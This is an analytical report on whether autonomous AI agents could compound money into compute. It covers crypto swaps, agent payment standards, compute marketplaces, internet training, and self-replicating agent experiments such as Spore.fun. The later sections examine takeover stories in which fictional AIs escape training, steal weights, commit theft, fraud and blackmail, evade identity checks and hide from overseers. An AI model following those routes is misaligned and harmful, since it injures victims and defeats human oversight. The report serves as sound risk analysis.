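| Layer | What anyone can do | Who can still intervene |
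|---|---|---|
| Self-held wallet | Hold and send tokens | Nobody directly, but investigators can trace the transfers |
| Decentralised exchange | Swap one token for another | The company behind the website, if there is one |
| Stablecoin | Hold and send digital dollars | The issuer |
| Payment standard for agents | Pay for single requests to online services | The issuer, the company that submits the payment, and the seller |
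| Compute marketplace | Hire chips or rent them out | The owner of each machine |
| Training over the internet | Contribute chips, in the most open projects | Whoever selects the contributions and stores the data |

### Swapping and holding tokens

A decentralised exchange is a smart contract that holds a pool of two tokens and swaps one for the other. In a common design, the contract sets the price so that the product of the two balances stays constant. If the pool holds X of one token and Y of the other, someone who pays in x receives, before fees,

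y = Y × x / (X + x)

Suppose a pool holds $10 million of ether and $10 million of a stablecoin.

| Ether paid in | Stablecoins received | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $99,000 | 1% |
| $1 million | $909,000 | 9% |
| $10 million | $5 million | 50% |

Liquidity is therefore thin for large sums, but trading slowly helps, because other traders refill the pool whenever its price differs from the price elsewhere. The Bybit hackers spent ten days swapping nearly $1.5 billion of tokens, mainly for bitcoin. These exchanges also swap tokens only for other tokens, so the holder still has to find a seller who accepts tokens.

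Most people reach such a contract through a company's website. A court can order the company to change the website, but the contract itself keeps working. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes an accidental failure at AWS in October 2025 that showed the difference. The failure took down the exchange Coinbase and several other platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running.

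Issuers can freeze stablecoins, which makes them less independent, but agents mostly use them anyway because their price hardly moves. Wu cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes bitcoin, had 36 language models make decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for 53 per cent of payments, but bitcoin 79 per cent of the time for long-term savings. An agent with these preferences would risk a freeze only on the money it was about to spend.

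If a seller of compute accepted tokens directly, it would have to cash out instead of the buyer, because it pays for electricity and chips in ordinary money. It could also lose tokens that investigators traced to a theft, so a careful seller would refuse such tokens or charge more for the risk. In the loop-gain formula, part of the loss would then move from k to b.

### How software agents pay

Card payments suit people who buy a few things a day but work poorly for agents that make thousands of purchases, each worth a fraction of a cent. Several companies have therefore published payment standards for agents. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists x402 from Coinbase, AP2 from Google, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, and the Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa. Of these, x402 has by far the most traffic.

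The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a code in the web's original rules that websites rarely used. When an agent requests a paid item, such as a page of data, the seller's server returns this code and a price. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount, usually in the stablecoin USDC. A company called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

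*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed x402 payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average, and traced where the payers' money came from and where the sellers' money went.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
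| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money only circulates within a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and seller belong to one linked group of wallets | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reaches somebody outside any known group | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Inflating the payment count this way is easy because the facilitator pays the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees. Some internal payments may reflect real business, such as a company moving money between its customers' agents, so the researchers put genuine demand at no more than $20.3 million. Only $188,000 of the unattributed money can be shown to have reached a service listed in the main public catalogue,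 and some of those payers may have had links to the sellers.

Even the full $44.1 million is about what Chainalysis estimates the Chinese-language money-laundering networks handle in a day. The 25,163 services advertised on Base direct payments to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. An agent that relied on selling to other agents would therefore saturate its market almost immediately.

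The total could be too low. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in this way, and Ling and colleagues counted only transfers submitted by known facilitators. Including all the others would add less than 3 per cent to the number of payments but raise their total value to $772 million. But monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

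The largest facilitator also handles 64 per cent of the payments on Base and 68 per cent on Solana, another blockchain. The standard is open and Base has about 30 facilitators, so the largest doesn't fully control access. But nearly all the payments use USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

### Renting chips from strangers

Compute marketplaces such as Akash and io.net connect people who own chips with customers who pay in tokens. Their advertised size is a poor guide to what a customer can rent. Wu reports that io.net lists 327,000 devices, including many fake ones from an attack in 2024, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Even if all 7,000 were H100s, they would be about 4 per cent of the 160,000 needed to train a model like Grok 4 in three months, and they would lack the fast links that such training needs. They would be more than enough to run copies for the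 thief in the opening example, who could afford about 460.

Akash does not appear to be larger. It earned about $1 million from rentals in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in later quarters. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for about 150 H100s running all quarter.

Some of these networks sell compute for far less than it costs them, and pay chip owners partly in newly created tokens. Chutes, the leading service on the Bittensor network, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers, according to Wu. Customers can get more compute per dollar from such a service than at list price, so b may be above one. But the discount lasts only while investors support the token's value, and in December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of tokens it creates.

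The machines still have owners, even though some marketplaces offer trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip whose contents even its owner cannot read. An agent can keep its wallet key there without the owner being able to copy it, but the owner can still unplug the machine, and a government can order the owner to do so. Wu notes that most of the machines are in rich countries, so their owners are usually within reach of a court.

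### Training over the internet

Transferring data between machines makes conventional training far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over typical home connections.

One of the two main ways to reduce the traffic is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines makes many updates by itself, then combines its changes with the other groups' changes. In tests, groups made up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

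The other is to send less each time. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which does both. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks by a factor of 146, from 131,072 bits to 896. The machine keeps what it left out and adds it to the next round.

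For a model with 72 billion weights, this cuts each upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which reduces the upload time on a connection of 1 gigabit per second from 38 minutes to 16 seconds. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a model of this size on Templar, part of the Bittensor network that anyone with suitable hardware can join. The table compares this run with two earlier ones whose organisers approved the participants. Training compute is estimated as six operations per weight for each fragment of text. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

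| Model | Weights | Training compute | Share of the Grok 4 estimate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and which got 65.6 per cent. This is a large step for training over the internet, but the model is still well behind the frontier. Renting the same compute would cost about $1 million at $3 per GPU-hour, and one AWS block of 512 H100s could supply it in four weeks. An actor with $1 million would therefore gain little from organising a training run over the internet if a cloud company would accept it as a customer.

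Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in the project to bring at least eight B200s, not a spare home computer. Renting eight would cost almost $50,000 a month at Nebius's October price. Fewer people took part than the schedule assumed, so the organisers had to extend it. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by the company Cloudflare, and a program called a validator scored the updates and chose which to use. Cloudflare could have closed the storage accounts, although the participants might have moved to another company.

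Larger and more open runs may exist, but the evidence for them is weaker. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a model with 107 billion weights over ordinary connections in July 2025, using technology it had developed with China Mobile. It started a public retraining in March 2026 and promised to publish the results. *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer article by an advocate of decentralised training, says the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights in June on thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards. Pluralis splits the model itself among the machines, so no participant needs enough memory for all of it.

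Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because copies of the model in different places can attempt tasks separately and send back only their answers. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. It went back to a central cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

### How far internet training can scale

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will not be the main limit on training models over the internet. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But in December 2025 the largest active network had only about 1/300 of the computing speed of a frontier data centre, and someone would have to supply the hardware to close that gap.

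To estimate how many chips such networks could attract, Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled computers. Volunteers for Folding@home, which simulates proteins, once supplied enough computing power to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the estimate for Grok 4. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

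The Bitcoin comparison probably overstates how many chips a network could attract. Bitcoin mining machines have few other uses, whereas AI chips can be rented out. Rents rose steeply after Epoch AI published its analysis, so a network now has to offer more to attract the same chips. An actor without money or a popular cause would have trouble offering enough.

Low-communication training is also somewhat less efficient. Using eight groups of machines instead of one has the same effect as dividing compute by 1.5. If this pattern held up to 10,000 groups, the same result would take about six times as much compute as with one group, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

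The loss with eight groups is small enough to matter for regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that governments can oversee training relatively easily because large data centres are visible and belong to few companies. If a customer can combine several medium-sized clusters at a modest loss, checks on single large orders will miss some training runs. The customer would still need to pay for all the chips, and each provider could see part of the work.

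### Harms that are hard to undo

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can do damage that an agent with a bank account cannot. They base this on four properties of blockchains: no authority can stop a transaction, nobody can change one afterwards, addresses carry no names, and smart contracts pay out automatically, so strangers can trade without trusting each other.

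In one example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If the scheme used a bank account, the bank could close the account and perhaps reverse some payments. With a smart contract, investigators may be unable to link the scheme to the agent, and the contract may keep taking money from victims after the agent has stopped running.

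Automatic payment is the most relevant property for the loop because a compute supplier who is certain to be paid has less reason to ask who the buyer is. Marino and Juels note that honest suppliers may not know they are serving an agent. But the same rules also mean that no bank will refund the agent if it pays a dishonest supplier or sends money to the wrong address.

Marino and Juels accept that their argument has limits. Exchanges that trade tokens for ordinary money can check customers, public records can reveal who owns an address, and some contracts include a way to stop them. They say nobody can freeze an account, which is true of bitcoin and ether but not of the stablecoins that agents mostly use, as they acknowledge elsewhere. They propose spending limits, tests before an agent gets access to a wallet, and human approval for unusual stablecoin payments. Spending limits and tests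 require a cooperative developer, but stablecoin issuers could impose the approval requirement on anyone who uses their tokens.

Wu notes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that the law hasn't settled who is responsible for an agent that an anonymous developer runs on decentralised infrastructure. Regulators also lack basic data, because no independent body monitors how many working chips the marketplaces have. A regulator who relied on io.net's registered total could overestimate its size more than a hundredfold.

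Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common independent agents are, not whether they exist, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This is plausible for a small agent that only needs to survive. But a growing agent needs more chips, more customers and larger swaps each cycle, and the permissionless markets for all of these are still small.

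### Agents that had to earn to survive

The best-documented attempt to combine these layers is Spore.fun, which a team at the company Phala launched in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed its agents for four months and interviewed the developers. Each agent issued its own meme coin and promoted it on the social network X. If the total value of its coins reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly changed settings. If it didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, it had to shut itself down.

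The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. At Nebius's October price, that would rent one H100 for almost three years.

| Part of the experiment | What the agents did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Issued and promoted coins | Traders' money, mostly speculation |
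| Compute | Paid rent from their own funds, by design | Phala's servers |
| Publicity | Wrote posts and replies | X's platform, with its limits and phone checks |
| Copying | Started offspring at the threshold | The rules, the software and later repairs |
| Shutdown | Ended themselves if they failed | A kill switch that the developers kept |

Automated traders known as snipers watched the agents' wallets and bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for other buyers. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Token holders could also vote on the traits of offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

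Spore.fun shows that software agents can issue a token, attract money and start copies of themselves without a person approving each step. But the agents sold nothing customers needed, and their income disappeared when traders lost interest. They all used the same language model, so their earnings bought more running time and copies but not a more capable model.

Later experiments have not produced a self-sustaining loop either. Dogariu and Pouwelse tested EternalSeedBox against a replica of the server market before any full launch. In *OpenLife* (2026), agents on the open internet had to earn their running costs, but websites blocked several of their attempts to make money. One agent made a sale for a negligible amount, which it discovered about a day later, and the agents still relied on outside funding for compute.

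## How takeover scenarios use the loop

None of the agents in these experiments turned its earnings into a more capable model. In published stories about AI takeover, AI systems often turn one skill into money, and money into compute, within days or months. The argument behind such stories has six premises:

1. The starting capability earns more than it costs to use.
2. The actor can spend the proceeds.
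3. The money buys enough compute to make a difference.
4. The extra compute raises the actor's earning power.
5. Loop gain stays above one until the actor is too strong to stop.
6. Nobody interrupts the loop before then.

A thief who steals $10 million, cashes it out and rents chips has shown that one turn of the loop can work, but not that the loop can lead to a takeover. That would require gain to stay above one while the sums grow, the easy opportunities run out and more people start looking for the thief.

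### Sums and times in six stories

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with an unusually full account of the loop, which Nautilus excerpted as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a secret team inside a company builds Prometheus, an AI that is extraordinarily good at programming other AI systems. On a Friday morning the team sets it to redesigning itself on the team's own computer cluster. That evening they put it to work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Every dollar spent on cloud computing earns more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the team doubles its money three times a day by reinvesting it.

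This growth soon stops at about $1 million a day, because tasks run short and higher earnings would attract attention. Friday evening to Sunday morning is about 36 hours, enough for four or five doublings, so the loop multiplies the team's money only about twentyfold before growth stops.

The team then looks for a bigger market. They calculate that a computer game made with $1 million of cloud computing could bring in $250 million in a week, but they reject this because Prometheus might escape through software that runs on customers' machines. They sell animated series instead, earning $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months. At that rate, income doubles about every 18 days instead of every eight hours. The team also builds data centres through shell companies, partly because renting so much compute would look suspicious. According to SuperSummary's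 *Life 3.0*, it eventually uses its wealth and news media to reshape the world's political order.

Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* describes a much faster takeover. An AI escapes from a training run, and on a Friday it finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars in total. It uses the flaw to secretly increase the supply by more than 20 per cent. By Saturday it has sold the extra coins and is renting all the AI chips it can find, and by Sunday it is spending its several hundred million dollars at $50 million an hour.

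At $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million would rent nearly 17 million H100s for an hour, about a hundred times the number needed for a three-month training run the size of Grok 4's. The story is set in an unspecified future that presumably has more chips, but even there $400 million would last only eight hours at $50 million an hour. Clippy uses its rented chips to search for software flaws and finds one that lets it take over more than a billion devices. After that, it gets most of its compute from hacking.

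In two stories from 2025, the AI has far more compute inside its developer than it ever buys. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's data centres. After Russian hackers obtain a copy, U3 gets onto the internet, where it does remote jobs, trades and runs scams. It spends everything it earns on GPUs and has the equivalent of 10,000 H100s after a few months, then stops growing to avoid notice.

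Renting 10,000 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost about $260 million a year. If U3, the AI in a story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, had started with a single eight-chip server and reached 10,000 H100s in four months, its compute would have doubled about every 12 days. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect progress to be this fast.

The other story is from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Renting those 3.2 million GPU-hours would cost almost $10 million. After the company sells access to Sable, copies of the AI steal its weights and acquire 2,000 GPUs of their own through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from server farms.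 These GPUs would cost about $4.4 million a month to rent, and they are only 1 per cent of the number used in the 16-hour run.

Sable then tries to improve itself and fails, because further training would change its goals and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It doesn't succeed until three years after it first emerged. Meanwhile, copies of a smaller version earn money as freelancers and scammers, and Sable designs a virus that causes cancer. People then devote every GPU in the world to running the smaller version, because it can design a cure for each patient.

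Four short scenarios from 2023 about a hypothetical AI model of 2030 barely involve money. In one, a user keeps asking the model for more facts about physics until collecting information becomes its overriding drive. The model hacks small data centres or personal computers and runs thousands of copies of itself, which together do 50 years of thinking in a week. The writer estimates that 2,500 copies would need about 1,000 H100s. Renting those for a week would cost about $500,000, so even a modest theft could have paid for them.

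Two other scenarios involve a cyberattack program that spreads beyond its target and a terrorist group that spends two years engineering a virus with a stolen model. Only the fourth resembles the loop. Companies let competing AI systems run their businesses, and over months or years one system becomes so successful that it puts a cheap robot with a hidden weapon into most homes.

The *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a 2025 variation on the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, follows a population of agents. In mid-2026, copies of a freely available model begin to spread without human control. Many start with cryptocurrency from people who want them to earn more. About 100,000 are running by November 2026, and 70 per cent of these concentrate on making money. The population doubles every six to seven weeks and reaches a million by about April 2027.

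In the scenario, bottlenecks make growth difficult beyond a saturation point, and its author expects no more than a few million agents. Running a million copies would cost about $5 billion a year at the 60 cents an hour estimated earlier for a copy of R1. To pay for that, the copies would have to earn more than twice what all cryptocurrency thieves took in 2024.

### Which conversions the writers show

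| Story | Earning money | Cash-out | Buying compute | Bought compute to capability | Saturation | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Detailed, with sums | Skipped, since customers pay in dollars | Cloud, then its own data centres | Mostly better and cheaper products | Yes, at $1 million a day | Secrecy prevents it |
| Clippy | One large theft, later another | One sentence | Detailed, with account limits | Faster search for flaws | Only in the gains from search | Yes, but too late |
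| Four scenarios of 2023 | In one of the four | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped; stolen compute runs more copies | No | Yes, and one outcome stays open |
| U3 | One sentence | Skipped | Only the total | Skipped; U3 improves inside its developer | No, but it stays small to hide | Rival AI systems and armies |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | Legal and illegal, without sums | Skipped | Detailed, with identity checks | Mostly more copies | Yes | Yes, throughout |
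| Sable | Several methods, without sums | Skipped | Only the total | Fails until the third year | No | Rival AI systems |

Cash-out gets the least attention in these scenarios. Clippy cashes out in about a day, through other cryptocurrencies and exchanges. At the pace of the Bybit hackers, laundering $400 million would take more than ten weeks.

Gwern takes the purchase of compute more seriously. Clippy, the AI in the story, gets past identity checks with stolen credentials. But new cloud accounts have limits, and raising them may require talking to a salesperson, so Clippy makes video calls using an artificial face. It finds chips much more easily than a buyer in the 2026 shortage would.

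Identity checks matter more in the Rogue Replication Timeline, where governments require cloud companies to make them extremely thorough. The companies object because the agents are good customers. One provider realises that it is probably hosting an advanced military model. The authorities would confiscate the model without paying compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. The episode is fictional, but the incentive is realistic, because a company that could break the loop may earn more by helping it continue.

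The same scenario also makes the most modest assumptions about what bought compute can do. The agents can fine-tune themselves and improve their tools, but they have too little compute to train a much better model. They become substantially more capable only when someone releases or leaks a stronger model. This fits the earlier estimates of what small budgets can achieve.

Resistance tends to arrive late in these scenarios. In Gwern's story, a government AI built with strict safeguards warns its supervisors to press the emergency button, but they decide to check the result first, and Clippy destroys the machine before they finish. One reader asked why slightly weaker models in the same world hadn't already taken over. A world that can build one Clippy probably contains many systems nearly as capable, including some that defenders could use. Clymer's scenario includes strong rivals. U3 replaces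 some of them but leaves others alone because they defend their data centres too well.

### Rerunning the stories with friction

Suppose each turn of the loop takes 60 days and losses match the earlier worked example, where about 27 cents of each dollar of income becomes working compute. Prometheus's earnings of just over $2 per dollar would then give a loop gain of about 0.5, so the Mechanical Turk business would shrink by almost half each turn. A company that customers pay in dollars would probably lose less. With the losses assumed earlier for a lawful earner, the gain would be about 1.4, and the twentyfold growth would take nearly a year and a half instead of a weekend.

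This might not rule out Tegmark's ending, because Prometheus made its first large gains on its developer's own cluster before it earned any money. The team used Mechanical Turk mainly to avoid asking the chief financial officer for cash, and its first film cost less than $1 million to make. The story depends much more on whether an unknown studio could rival the largest media companies within three months.

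In the week when it takes over the world, Clippy spends money to rent at least a hundred times its previous compute. If the money lasts eight hours, the same search without it would take about 800 hours, or a month, assuming the search divides well among many machines. Clippy could still take over the same billion devices, if nobody had found it or repaired the flaw by then.

Hacked devices are a poor substitute for AI chips, however. Systems engineers consulted for the 2023 scenarios thought that large models would run about a thousand times less efficiently on consumer hardware than on specialised chips. By that estimate, a billion devices would do the work of at most about a million AI chips. That could still run an enormous number of copies, though slow connections would make training much harder.

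With a loop gain of 1.33 and a 60-day cycle, U3 would take about four years to grow its outside cluster from eight chips to 10,000. Clymer's story covers about two years, so U3 would not get most of that cluster in time. It would still control its developer's data centres, where it does most of its thinking. But it also uses its outside income to set up laboratories for biological weapons, so it would need another source of money, such as a single large theft. Delay would be dangerous for U3 because its rivals grow stronger every day. The story's ending would still be possible, but less certain.

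The losses would hardly affect Sable. It would have to steal about $13 million a month to rent 2,000 GPUs, assuming it lost half the stolen money in cashing out and paid 50 per cent above list price. One theft as large as the $300 million taken from Kelp DAO would cover the rent for almost two years. Sable could also avoid paying by diverting existing servers, and most of its copies run on chips that customers pay for.

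Three of the four 2023 scenarios contain no financial loop to slow down. The fourth, about competing companies, would take longer if its loop were slower, which would give regulators more time to notice what the robots contained.

Compounding matters most in the Rogue Replication Timeline. With a gain of 1.33 and a 60-day cycle, 100,000 agents would grow to only about 200,000 by April 2027, instead of a million. If gain fell below one, their numbers would decline once the start-up money ran out. With fewer agents, the crises that push the United States and China to cooperate would be milder. But even in the original version, the rogue agents don't take over the world. The story ends with two blocs sharing power under a treaty that also binds their superintelligent AI systems.

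In the scenarios where an AI takes over, the loop mostly provides a head start or some useful extra money. Evidence that thieves lose half their proceeds is therefore a weak objection to these endings. It would be a stronger objection to show that an AI couldn't secretly control its developer's data centres, or that one flaw couldn't give access to a billion devices. The loop's limited role also makes the scenarios weak evidence that money can compound into overwhelming power.

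### Can a story be evidence?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to believe the details of the Sable story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they write that every detail is an opportunity to be wrong and that Sable follows one of many routes to the same end. They rely on the arguments in the first part of the book and use the story to make those arguments vivid. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because a true account of the future would contain details too strange for readers to accept.

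Sable could get money for GPUs through theft, fraud or blackmail, or it could divert someone else's servers. If each of these four methods had an even chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work 94 per cent of the time. They are not independent, though, because the first three all require Sable to buy chips. A shortage or a strict identity check could block all three, leaving only the option of diverting servers.

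Some details of a takeover scenario can change without weakening it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how the makers of a video version changed Sable, the scenario's AI. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The makers made it more like current models to show that a dangerous scenario may not require a major breakthrough in how AI systems work.

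The book's best-known defence of this approach is a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Clymer similarly asks readers who find his ending implausible to remember the difference between a blogger and a vastly more capable AI. But he is uneasy about relying on unexplained brilliance, which he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps".

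Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a strong title should be full of evidence, but that this one relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and a fictional story that takes up one of its three parts.

The chess comparison is also weakest for the stage when an AI most needs the loop, while it is still acquiring resources. People know that Stockfish wins because they have seen chess programs win many games under fixed rules. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas an AI that needs the loop starts with little money or computing power and has to get more from people who may refuse.

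Even if a cleverer system would find a route that nobody has thought of, we don't know how long that route would take, so we don't know whether defenders would have time to act. Suppose an AI spends 7 days of a 60-day cycle on its own work and the other 53 waiting for launderers, sellers and deliveries. If it did its own work instantly, the cycle would shorten by only 12 per cent. It might avoid the waiting by doing something completely different, but without knowing what that is, we can't assume it would take a day rather than a year.

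Another critic of the book argues that there is a huge range of capability in which AI systems outperform human experts but can't take over the world alone. Within that range, the outcome depends heavily on how people and other AI systems respond. An actor that needs the loop in order to grow is in this range. Appeals to superintelligence therefore do least to show that such an actor could take over, because it can't yet count on finding the routes a superintelligence would find.

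The blogger Scott Alexander considers a different objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, which is that the case for AI danger depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail or take a very long time to come true. He replies that it is hard to choose probabilities for these assumptions that leave less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the full disaster within a decade.

He is discussing AI risk in general, but the arithmetic is also useful for the loop. If each of the loop's six premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be a 26 per cent chance that all six were true. At 60 per cent each, the figure would be just under 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the AI is a superb hacker should use much higher numbers for several premises at once, since the same skill helps it steal money, hide from investigators and break into other people's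 servers. A low result would also apply only to this loop, not to other routes to takeover.

Working out the four 2023 scenarios in detail made their writer moderately less worried about catastrophe, because some of them, including the ones about hacking and biological weapons, were harder to make work than he had expected. He gave each scenario a 3 to 20 per cent chance that something like it was possible.

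Other people can also check scenarios that give dates and numbers. The Rogue Replication Timeline has about 100,000 uncontrolled agents running in November 2026. At 60 cents an hour each, they would need roughly $500 million of compute a year. Yet Qu and colleagues, writing in 2026, knew of no complete example of an agent that supported itself independently. Some could have gone unnoticed, and the scenario also counts agents that earn money for their owners. But a population of that size would be hard to miss, so its growth is at least behind the scenario's schedule.
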